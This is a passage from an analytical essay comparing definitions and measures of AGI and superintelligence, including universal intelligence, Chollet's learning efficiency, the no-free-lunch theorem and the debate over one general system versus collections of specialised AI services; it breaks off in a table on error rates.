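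The equal weights are also easy to criticize, since it is odd for speed to count as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. For GPT-5, however, changing the weights makes a fairly small difference. Leaving out speed gives a score of 54 out of 90, or 60%, and counting memory storage twice gives 57 out of 110, or 52%.

What counts as having an ability can matter more. A developer can partly make up for missing long-term memory by giving the model a very long text to read at the start of each session, or by letting it search a file of notes. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they hide the weakness. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, and it fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. A grader who accepted a good system of notes as long-term memory and gave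 it full marks would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 67%.

I think the grader should look at the results here. People also keep diaries, and we still consider a doctor who consults a patient's file able to do the job. If the notes fail after three weeks, a test of that length will reveal the problem.

### Whether tests made for people work on machines

GPT-4 scored 0 out of 1 for recognising letters and 3 out of 3 for writing. A person who can't tell which letter is missing from a short word is likely to have wider trouble with reading and writing. GPT-4's failure on this test didn't indicate such trouble, because language models process text in chunks called tokens rather than letter by letter.

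Psychologists derived the ten abilities from the way test scores vary together among people. The main objection to using human psychometrics (the science of mental testing) on machines is that machines' scores may vary together differently. Morris and colleagues warn that many psychometric tests may not measure in a computer what they measure in a person, and want researchers to check each test before using it.

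Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They test each narrow ability separately, so they don't have to assume that a machine with good deduction also has good induction. They also cite studies that found many AI capabilities improve together as the computing power used in training increases. This is weaker support than it looks, because a bigger training run might improve many unrelated abilities at once.

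*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) is more cautious. It starts with abilities that recur across psychology textbooks, such as attention, memory and cognitive control, and then redefines them for language models. This seems the right way to use research on humans. Testers can learn from psychology which abilities to look for, but they need evidence from machines to know whether a particular test detects them.

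### Comparing machines with a sample of people

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier tests, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. A score out of ten for memory, for example, doesn't show how many people would do better. Burnell and colleagues also think earlier tests leave out parts of human cognition.

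Their own taxonomy has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Neither mathematics nor speed is a separate faculty. Speed is excluded because it depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it throughout.

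They propose a procedure in three stages:

1. Testers give the AI a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high-school degree.
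3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the people the AI outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

According to Burnell and colleagues, an AI that beats the median person on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. This standard is demanding, because well below half of people would meet it themselves. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real proportion would be higher.

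Burnell and colleagues also describe an AI at the 99th percentile on every faculty. They prefer this to requiring the AI to beat the best person in the sample, because one person's top score is very uncertain. They would still want to scrutinize such an AI further, since no practical sample includes the full range of human talent.

They differ from Hendrycks and colleagues on tools. They would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and users never use the model on its own. They admit that, by this standard, a person would count as more intelligent after picking up a calculator. An AI that looks up historical dates on the internet also demonstrates search rather than memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

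The proposal's weak point is the link between the faculties and real work. Burnell and colleagues expect an AI that can't plan to struggle with long projects, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate such relationships, so they also recommend testing AI on actual jobs. The three profiles they published describe hypothetical systems, and they found few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

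### Intelligence across all possible environments

A definition could avoid human abilities altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. A game of chess is an environment, and so is a job. Their formula is:

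Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
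| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |

The sum needs weights because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They point out that intelligence tests rely on it too. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

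Two environments adapted from their paper show how the formula works. In "alternation", the agent chooses up or down in each round and earns 1/2ᵏ in round k if its choice differs from the previous round's. An agent that always changes its choice earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, for a total of 1/2.

In "slide", the agent is at the bottom of a playground slide and can rest or climb. Resting in round k earns 1/2ᵏ⁺⁴. Climbing earns nothing, but the agent slides down in the next round, and sliding in round k earns 1/2ᵏ. An agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total. One that climbs at every opportunity gives up the small rewards for resting but earns more overall: 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, which adds up to 1/3.

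Suppose these are the only environments, and alternation has a complexity of 3 bits and slide has 5. (Real programs would be longer.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A always alternates but never climbs, so its score is 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/32 × 1/16, or about 0.064. Agent B never alternates but always climbs, and agent C does the best thing in both.

| Agent | Reward in alternation | Reward in slide | Score if alternation is simpler (3 bits and 5) | Score if slide is simpler (5 bits and 3) |
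|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0.064 | 0.023 |
| B | 0 | 1/3 | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.073 | 0.057 |

The last column shows the most serious objection to the formula. A program's length depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs it. If the slide environment is the simpler one on a different machine, B scores higher than A, although neither agent has changed.

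Legg and Hutter note that switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But the complexity is in an exponent, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that for any computable agent, some choice of machine brings its score as close as you like to the maximum. Another choice brings AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be optimal, close to the minimum. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective without a natural reference machine, which nobody had found.

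Other critics object to the preference for simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

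Another obstacle, a practical one, is that no program can calculate K exactly for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a usable test and acknowledged that building one is not straightforward.

Legg and Hutter now use the formula more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, states that the score is not meant literally. The paper uses it to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with AGI at roughly the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues. It also suggests that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the set to tasks of present and future human interest. That would make the measure more relevant to people, but somebody would again have to decide which tasks to include.

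The formula still measures breadth of ability, which a task list can miss. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because it earns almost no reward outside chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still play well, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

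### Learning as the criterion

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly, but the adult can do much more, partly because of experience. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn as fast as the problem allows. Their formula reflects this because it counts rewards from the first round. In the alternation task, an agent that only starts to alternate in round 6 earns 1/32 in total, a sixteenth of what it could have earned.

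In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence solely in terms of learning, as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that a developer can make a system skilled at any one task, either by programming the solution or by giving the system enough practice. High skill at a task may therefore reflect the developer's intelligence rather than the system's.

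Leaving out some weights and averages, Chollet's measure for a task looks like this:

efficiency = difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is what the system had at the start, and experience is what it met while learning. The difficulty of generalising is high when the test cases differ greatly from the practice cases. Suppose that three systems reach the same skill at a new board game, with a difficulty of 0.5 in each case, and that we can measure knowledge and experience in the same units:

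| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 900 | 0.0005 |
| Q | 100 | 100 | 0.0025 |
| R | 900 | 100 | 0.0005 |

P, Q and R would all get the same mark on a test of final skill. On Chollet's measure, Q is five times as intelligent as P, which needed far more practice. R practised as little as Q, but only because its developers had built most of the answer into it.

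Chollet's full definition is hard to apply because it measures knowledge and experience with the same kind of program length that Legg and Hutter use, which nobody can calculate exactly. As a practical test, Chollet created ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as counting and the idea of an object.

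Language models make experience harder to measure. When a model solves a new puzzle after three examples, its experience could be counted as those three examples or as the vast amount of text it was trained on. Genewein and colleagues argue that because universal intelligence describes a learning method, the fair comparison is with the method that trained a language model, not with the finished model. A similar question for people is whether to count millions of years of evolution as prior knowledge.

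Some researchers agree that learning matters but don't think it should be the only criterion. Burnell and colleagues count it as one of ten faculties, and list Chollet's work among the efforts that don't cover the full breadth of human cognition. *A Definition of AGI* places the ability that ARC tests within on-the-spot reasoning, which counts for at most 10% of the total. Chollet could reply that a system that learns efficiently across a wide enough range of tasks would acquire the other abilities as it needed them. That may be true, but a test that uses only one kind of puzzle can't show it.

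People who use AI may also care little about how it learned. An AI tax adviser that needed a million practice returns is as useful as one that needed a hundred, if both now give correct advice. But when parliament passes a new tax law, the efficient learner can read it, work through a few examples and start advising, while the other may need another million returns, and nobody has yet filed any under the new law.

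## The view that human tasks are the wrong standard

A definition based on learning doesn't have to mention people, and some researchers think no definition of advanced AI should use them as its standard. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he has "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. But he objects to calling that goal general.

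*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun wrote with Judah Goldfeder and two others, gives the full case. It argues that a goal for the field should be achievable and consistent, and that researchers should be able to measure progress towards it. Doing anything computable is not achievable with finite resources. Doing anything humans can do may be achievable, but Goldfeder and colleagues consider it inconsistent to call such a limited set of tasks general. That goal also leaves out useful tasks that people can't do. Progress towards performing every task is hard to measure because the list of tasks keeps growing.

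### Whether human intelligence is general

Goldfeder and colleagues reject two reasons people give for calling human intelligence general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do a great many things. They object that such an adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that humanity as a whole can specialise in anything. They respond that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is much weaker than programs that are not particularly hard to write, so he is good at chess only compared with other people. They argue that evolution fitted humans to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

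LeCun was blunter on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, where he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he described the brain as an approximate Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation), so in theory it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

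The Turing-machine argument would also apply to a laptop with unlimited memory, which could carry out any computation, but that wouldn't make it intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. The invention of chess is better evidence for Hassabis's view. Our ancestors didn't need to invent chess or design aircraft to survive, so human abilities must extend well beyond the tasks that evolution selected for, even if they cover very little of what is computable.

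A definition based on coverage, such as "AI that can do every cognitive task humans can do", picks out the same machines whether human abilities are general or narrow. LeCun says his disagreement is with the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the wording of a field's goal matters, because a belief in human generality encourages researchers to imitate people and neglect tasks such as predicting the shapes of proteins. That is a good reason to add tasks to the list of required tasks, but not to remove the human ones.

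### Speed of adaptation as the alternative

Their own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, still includes human tasks in the standard. It is AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It doesn't have to master everything at once. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

Suppose there are 100 tasks. System M can already do 90 of them but needs a year to learn another. System N can do only 10 but learns a new one each day. M has higher coverage today, but N adapts much faster. If N forgets nothing, after 90 days it will be able to do all 100 tasks, while M will still be able to do 90. An employer should therefore choose M for work needed this week but N when planning for next year.

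The proposal is close to Chollet's definition, except that Goldfeder and colleagues don't want to measure progress against humans. It has two gaps. First, a developer might make a system learn faster just by buying more chips, so a fair comparison would have to fix the resources each system may use. Goldfeder and colleagues mention realistic resource limits but don't specify any. Second, they acknowledge that they haven't defined which tasks are useful, and leave that to others. The proposal still needs a list of tasks, because the ranking of systems can depend on which tasks are included and how much each counts. If one system learns board games in an hour and languages in a year, and another does the reverse, nobody can say which adapts faster without deciding how much games and languages count.

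### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun and his co-authors also have a mathematical argument, based on the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) summarise one of these theorems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*: across all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner gets an average of exactly 50% of unseen cases right.

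A lamp is enough to show why. It was on for the first two days, and a learner has to predict days 3 and 4. One learner expects the pattern to continue and predicts "on, on". Another expects it to break and predicts "off, off". There are four possible outcomes:

| Days 3 and 4 | Correct predictions by the learner that expects continuation | Correct predictions by the learner that expects a break |
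|---|---|---|
| On, on | 2 | 0 |
| On, off | 1 | 1 |
| Off, on | 1 | 1 |
| Off, off | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1 out of 2** | **1 out of 2** |

Any other rule would also average 1 out of 2, because the lamp is on in half of the outcomes for each day. A longer record wouldn't help, because if all outcomes count equally, a lamp that has been on for a thousand days is as likely to be off tomorrow as on.

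*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the example of two scientists who test the same set of learning methods on their data. One adopts the method that did best, and the other the method that did worst. The two scientists do equally well on new cases when averaged over all possible problems. If the theorem ruled out a machine that learns across many fields, it would also rule out science.

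The theorem has so little bearing on human tasks because it averages over every possible problem with equal weight, and nearly all possible problems are random noise. Legg and Hutter measure a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and at most one in a million random sequences of zeros and ones has a program even 21 bits shorter than the sequence itself. Real data are very different, since people compress photographs and recordings every day. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says the assumption that noise is as likely as structure "seems absurd" for any real situation. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some learners do better than others when simpler problems get more weight, though real computers can only approximate the ideal learners it describes.

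Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether different fields share enough structure for one learner to work in many of them. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image by making every number a pixel, and trained a network designed for computer vision on the results. The network predicted well even though the images looked nothing like natural ones. They also found that GPT-3, an early language model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate. Even untrained language models with random settings gave higher probabilities to simple sequences. A preference for simplicity seems to help in many fields.

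Wolpert would not accept this as a refutation. He used the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and never claimed that it describes the world. Showing that real problems aren't equally likely doesn't show which learner suits them, and a learner does well only if its assumptions fit the problems it meets. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) accepts this limit but argues that many standard learning methods take a set of assumptions as an input, along with the data, so it is fair to ask whether a method does as well as possible given those assumptions.

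Every learner has a bias, including the human brain. LeCun concludes that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. But those tasks could still include every task that people do, even if they are a tiny share of all possible tasks.

The theorem also concerns which learner is best, while definitions of AGI require only human-level performance. A broad system might lose to a dedicated chess program and still beat Magnus Carlsen. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but one method can cover many tasks. For example, there are infinitely many sums, and a child who learns one method of addition can do any that are short enough to write down.

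### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* takes the dependence on tasks further. In Majumdar's framework, calling a system AGI requires specifying a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. The system must then satisfy nine conditions. The first, breadth, requires a set score on a large enough share of randomly drawn tasks. Others include learning from experience and coping with small changes to a task.

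The first theorem is that the verdict can change when the mix of tasks changes. The proof uses a system that does well on one task and badly on another. It passes when only the first task comes up and fails when only the second does. This is also why coverage needs a stated list of tasks.

Another theorem concerns how easily a system can lose its status as AGI. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks to qualify, and currently succeeds on all of them. If a task it can't do comes to make up 6% of the mix, its success rate falls to 94% and it no longer qualifies. Majumdar describes such changes as "arbitrarily small", but the proof only covers changes larger than the permitted failure rate, which is 5% here. If the new task makes up 1% of the mix, the system succeeds on 99% and still qualifies.

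Majumdar shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs. If a system that qualifies as AGI is changed so that it must first finish some long computation, it still qualifies only if that computation ends, and no program can always tell whether a computation will end. Majumdar assumes that systems and tasks have finite descriptions that a computer can simulate, and that at least one system qualifies and at least one does not.

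These assumptions are hard to reconcile with the resource limits in Majumdar's own definition. If a system has an hour for each task and the list is finite, an examiner can run it on every task, stop it after an hour, and always reach a verdict. Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program.

An examiner can test a random sample of tasks if the list is too long to test in full. If a system passes 970 of 1,000 sampled tasks, its true success rate is very probably between 96% and 98%. That isn't a certificate in Majumdar's sense, but driving examiners don't prove that a candidate will be safe on every road either. Majumdar also concludes that plans for AI to improve itself make no sense if they rely on the AI certifying its own generality. An AI that tested its successors, as engineers test their products, would not need such a certificate.

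Majumdar considers forecasts of when AGI will arrive formally meaningless unless they specify the tasks. This is a fair criticism of many public statements, but forecasters can meet it by specifying the tasks humans can do. The human standard also excludes problems that no computer could solve, since people can't solve those either.

### Trade-offs between abilities

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies children, rejects the idea of general intelligence. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Gopnik says that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning because their minds are changing so fast. Gopnik thinks similar limits apply to machines, and calls AGI little more than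 "a very good marketing slogan".

If that is right, Legg and Hutter's question about whether a child is as intelligent as an adult can't be answered until somebody specifies the problem. The usual reply is that people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, which many psychologists attribute to a single underlying factor. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist whom Scientific American also interviewed, disputes this and thinks intelligence tests mostly reflect what a culture currently values. But even if the factor is real, it doesn't refute Gopnik, because abilities can be correlated across people while each person still faces trade-offs between them. Similarly, families with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars because some families are richer than others, yet each family still has to choose how to divide its money.

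A better reply is that a trade-off limits what a system can do with fixed resources, but developers can add more. Suppose matching an adult takes six units of computing power for learning and six for planning. A system with ten units can match adults at one but not both. With sixteen, it can exceed them at both. Gopnik's example may be harder to overcome, because the rapid change that helps children learn also disrupts their planning. A computer might avoid this disruption by keeping one part stable while another learns, though it would then have to pass what it learned between them.

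Trade-offs are therefore a strong objection to ranking all minds on one scale, and a reason to distrust any single score, but they are a weaker objection to coverage, which only requires a pass mark on each task. Most adults can both learn a new card game and plan a holiday, so one mind can have both abilities, at least at that level.

### Whether a vague boundary matters

All these critics can point to real vagueness in the idea of AGI. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answered this kind of complaint by comparing progress towards AGI to a drive towards the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Two passengers might argue for an hour about where the Bay Area begins and whether they have arrived, but they know which way they are going, and the argument ends by the time they reach the middle of San Francisco. Similarly, an AI that matched the best experts at every cognitive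 task would satisfy almost anyone's definition of AGI, apart from those that also require physical work or low cost.

Comparing AI with humans works best if AI would meet the rival definitions of AGI at about the same time. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, says this once seemed likely. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a schoolchild to that of a PhD graduate, it might have met all the definitions almost together. Instead it is far better at some things than at others, so it may meet one definition long before the next. Toner notes that serious people had announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away.

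How much this matters depends on what the boundary is used for. Someone driving to meet friends in San Francisco can ignore where the Bay Area begins, but a driver whose contract pays on arrival in the Bay Area has to know. For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar contract, with terms that depended on whether AI had crossed a boundary of this kind.

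## One superhuman system or many specialised ones

OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft referred to "a highly autonomous system", in the singular, and most early writers also pictured a single machine. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine was one entity that outdid every person at everything. According to Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used a similar definition. Drexler instead proposes a growing collection of specialised services that can together do everything, although none of them is general.

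Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define superintelligence in a way that allows for either a single system or many specialised ones. They define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence has to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with unlimited technology they could first build a superintelligence and then have it do the work.

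They also say that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances, or running copies, acting in the world in parallel. They set the threshold high partly to avoid having to say where an individual stops and a collective starts.

A million copies of one model can do more work than a single copy, and do it faster, but they can't do any new kinds of task. If the model can't read an X-ray, neither can its copies. A million specialists could each have different skills. The dispute is about whether any single component has to be general, however many are running.

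### The case for one general system

The AI safety researcher Ngo (2019) points out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that people reuse most of their faculties for most tasks, and that services with similar needs would probably work more efficiently as one system. Suppose each of 1,000 tasks takes 10 units of training, of which 8 go on abilities that all the tasks share, such as understanding language, and 2 on the task itself. Training 1,000 specialists from scratch takes 10,000 units, while one system that learns the shared abilities once needs only 8 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,008.

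Many tasks also cross the boundaries between fields, or don't divide neatly at all. Ngo's example is writing his critique of Drexler. He drew on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that came from conversations, essays and general background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. It isn't obvious how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay.

People specialise largely because life is short. Someone who spends ten years training as a surgeon can't spend those years learning law, and can pass on the skill only by teaching. But a developer can copy a program along with everything it has learned, as Genewein and colleagues note, so spreading a skill takes far less effort than learning it did. Similar copies can also keep pooling what they learn.

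A large group of such copies might also be easier to organise than a large company. People exchange information slowly, so large organisations need deep hierarchies, whereas an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast human-level systems would amount to superintelligence, even if no single system were more capable than a person.

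The history of deep learning also supports the case for a single system. Engineers used to assemble vision and language systems from separate parts, each with its own job. Networks trained end to end, from the raw input to the final output, then did better. The AI safety researcher Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects general AI to follow the same pattern. Shah expects collections of services to come first, because structured approaches need less computing power, but then to lose to a single system at most tasks. Ngo's explanation is that people don't understand thinking well enough to choose the best division of labour within a mind. This is an argument against parts whose jobs people have to assign and understand. A single system could still have parts, as a brain does, if it learned them itself.

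### General capability without a general agent

Drexler calls the alternative Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Its basic unit is the service, which Shah defines as an AI system that does a particular task within limits on its output, resources and time. A translation service, for example, takes in text, returns a translation and stops. To translate superbly, it may need to know a lot of chemistry, history and psychology, but it uses that knowledge only to translate.

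Larger services use smaller ones, as a building contractor hires plumbers and electricians. To find the right service for each task, Drexler suggests giving every task and service a position in a space with many dimensions, with similar ones close together. The search then becomes a matter of finding the nearest point. In 2017, search algorithms could already find the 100 nearest points among more than ten million within milliseconds.

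If no existing service is close enough to a task, services that develop other services can create a new one. They interpret the customer's request, ask about anything unclear, suggest designs, build and test the product, and improve it once people are using it. A collection that can develop new services in this way can in principle extend itself to any task. Drexler therefore treats "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as equivalent to "general" in AGI.

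If AI can gradually take over all human tasks, that includes the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing chips, inventing training methods and writing tests. The resulting tools then help to produce better ones. I. J. Good expected this kind of acceleration from a machine that could design its own successors. In Drexler's version, no machine has to redesign itself or even do every part of the research.

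CAIS only works if the ability to learn can be separated from competence. In people the two usually go together, but an expert who took a drug that blocked new memories would still be an expert. AI developers routinely train a system and then release a version that no longer changes. Conversely, a perfectly general learning method could learn any particular skill, but it would never have the time, data and computing power to learn them all. In CAIS, the development process as a whole has the general ability to learn, and each product has only the competence it needs.

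A collection's coverage therefore depends on how long the tester will wait. A translation agency that gets its first order for a rare language might be willing to wait a day for a system to build the service, but the crew of a drifting ship with an unfamiliar engine fault might not have that long. A general system could also fail to repair the engine, but it could start immediately, using what it knew about other engines.

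*Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander's essay on Drexler's report, argues that engineers can build separate systems for separate abilities, whereas evolution had to cram writing, invention and strategic planning into one kind of intelligence. At the time, Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo were two different AIs, and nobody had a reason to write one that did both. Shah's summary makes a comparison with vehicles, since engineers build a racing car for speed and a bus for passengers rather than one "generally capable vehicle".

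Drexler accepts that general agents may someday exist. Many people want to build one, and a good collection of services would make it easier for them. But he argues that such an agent would add little practical value, because the services could already do whatever it could do.

### A network that nobody designed

In CAIS, people deliberately set up the development process that produces the services. General capability might also arise without anyone planning it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this possibility patchwork AGI, in which a network of agents with complementary skills is general as a group, although each agent falls short of AGI.

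For example, a group of four AI agents can produce a financial report even if none of them could do so alone. Agent A takes the request and has agent B find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results.

Tomašev and colleagues expect costs to push the economy towards specialised systems, because the most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose a large general model costs 10 cents per use, a small specialist costs 1 cent, and making the specialist costs $1,000. The specialist saves 9 cents per use, so it pays for itself after about 11,100 uses. A firm that processes a million invoices a year should have one, but the general model is the better choice for a single letter to the planning office.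 On these figures, specialists would handle most tasks by volume, but the economy would still need a general model for rare ones.

Specialised agents can form a patchwork AGI only if they can find one another, describe what they need and exchange results. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think that shared protocols may matter as much as the agents' own skills. They name two existing protocols, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google Cloud's Agent2Agent.

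The other condition is the level of transaction costs, here meaning what a firm spends to connect agents to its systems and reorganise work around them. With both electricity and computers, this kind of spending held down measured productivity for a time before it paid off. If these costs stay high, few agents will connect to each other and general capability will come late, if at all. If common standards bring them close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

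An orchestrator is a program that divides up a job and assigns the pieces to agents. A better one might suddenly make the whole network more capable without any change to the agents themselves. Tomašev and colleagues don't think a central orchestrator is strictly necessary, since agents could buy skills from one another in a market.

People might fill some of the remaining gaps, but a network that could call on people for anything would trivially be able to do whatever people can. Tomašev and colleagues therefore count a network that includes people only in a weaker sense, and only if the AI agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow or physical jobs.

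### Whether human experts are collections too

Some researchers wouldn't call a patchwork of specialised systems intelligent, however much it could do. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", as physicists do when they apply one inverse-square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. They don't think "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" meet that standard. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human expertise wouldn't meet it either.

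The evidence comes from decades of psychology research. In 1980 Gick and Holyoak asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without damaging the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had already read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once, but when the story was part of a memory test, only 3 of 15 found the solution. Experts also do surprisingly badly just outside their field. Kilov cites studies in which neurologists performed poorly on heart cases and radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Even small changes within a field can cause experts difficulty. When researchers altered the rules of bridge, stronger players had more trouble adapting than weaker ones.

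Kilov concludes that experts mostly accumulate separate routines, and that we mistake a very large stock of them for flexibility. If we call that intelligence in people, then to be consistent we would have to call it intelligence in an "archipelago of experts", an AI made of millions of weakly linked specialised modules.

As a reply to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell this is fairly convincing, but it doesn't show that an archipelago could do everything people can. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, every participant solved the tumour problem after being told to use the story. A hint was enough for them to connect two distant subjects, but an archipelago might contain no system that could use such a hint. The neurologist who is poor at cardiology can also retrain as a cardiologist, read a lease and calm a frightened patient. Human experts have broad abilities in common with other people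 as well as their narrow expertise. An archipelago might therefore match the best specialist at thousands of tasks and still do worse than the median adult at the miscellaneous tasks that fall between its specialties.

### Dividing a job and putting it back together

A collection of specialised systems needs something to coordinate it, and that coordinator may have to be a general agent. Ngo argues that combining modules to do a new task well takes a broad understanding of the world. An overseer with that understanding and the ability to carry out long plans would closely resemble the agent that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary. Drexler would probably reply, as Ngo acknowledges, that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. The disagreement then depends on whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one, and nobody can answer that engineering question from first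 principles.

Errors compound over the steps of a job. If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ = 0.599). A job with 100 such steps would succeed 0.6% of the time. To finish the ten-step job 95% of the time, a team would need a 99.5% success rate on each step.

A single system that works through ten steps has the same problem, so this alone isn't an argument against collections. But a collection also has to pass work between specialists. If each of the nine handoffs between ten specialists garbles something essential 2% of the time, the success rate drops from 60% to 0.599 × 0.98⁹, or 50%. However, the specialists may be better at their own steps. With a success rate of 98% on each step and the same handoffs, they finish the job 68% of the time, compared with 60% for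 the single system. They lose that advantage once more than about 3.4% of handoffs go wrong.

Checking changes these figures a great deal. In the table below, a checker examines the result of every step in the original job. When it rejects a result, the worker tries once more, again with a 95% chance of success, and the second result is final.

| Checker | Success on each step | Success on the whole job |
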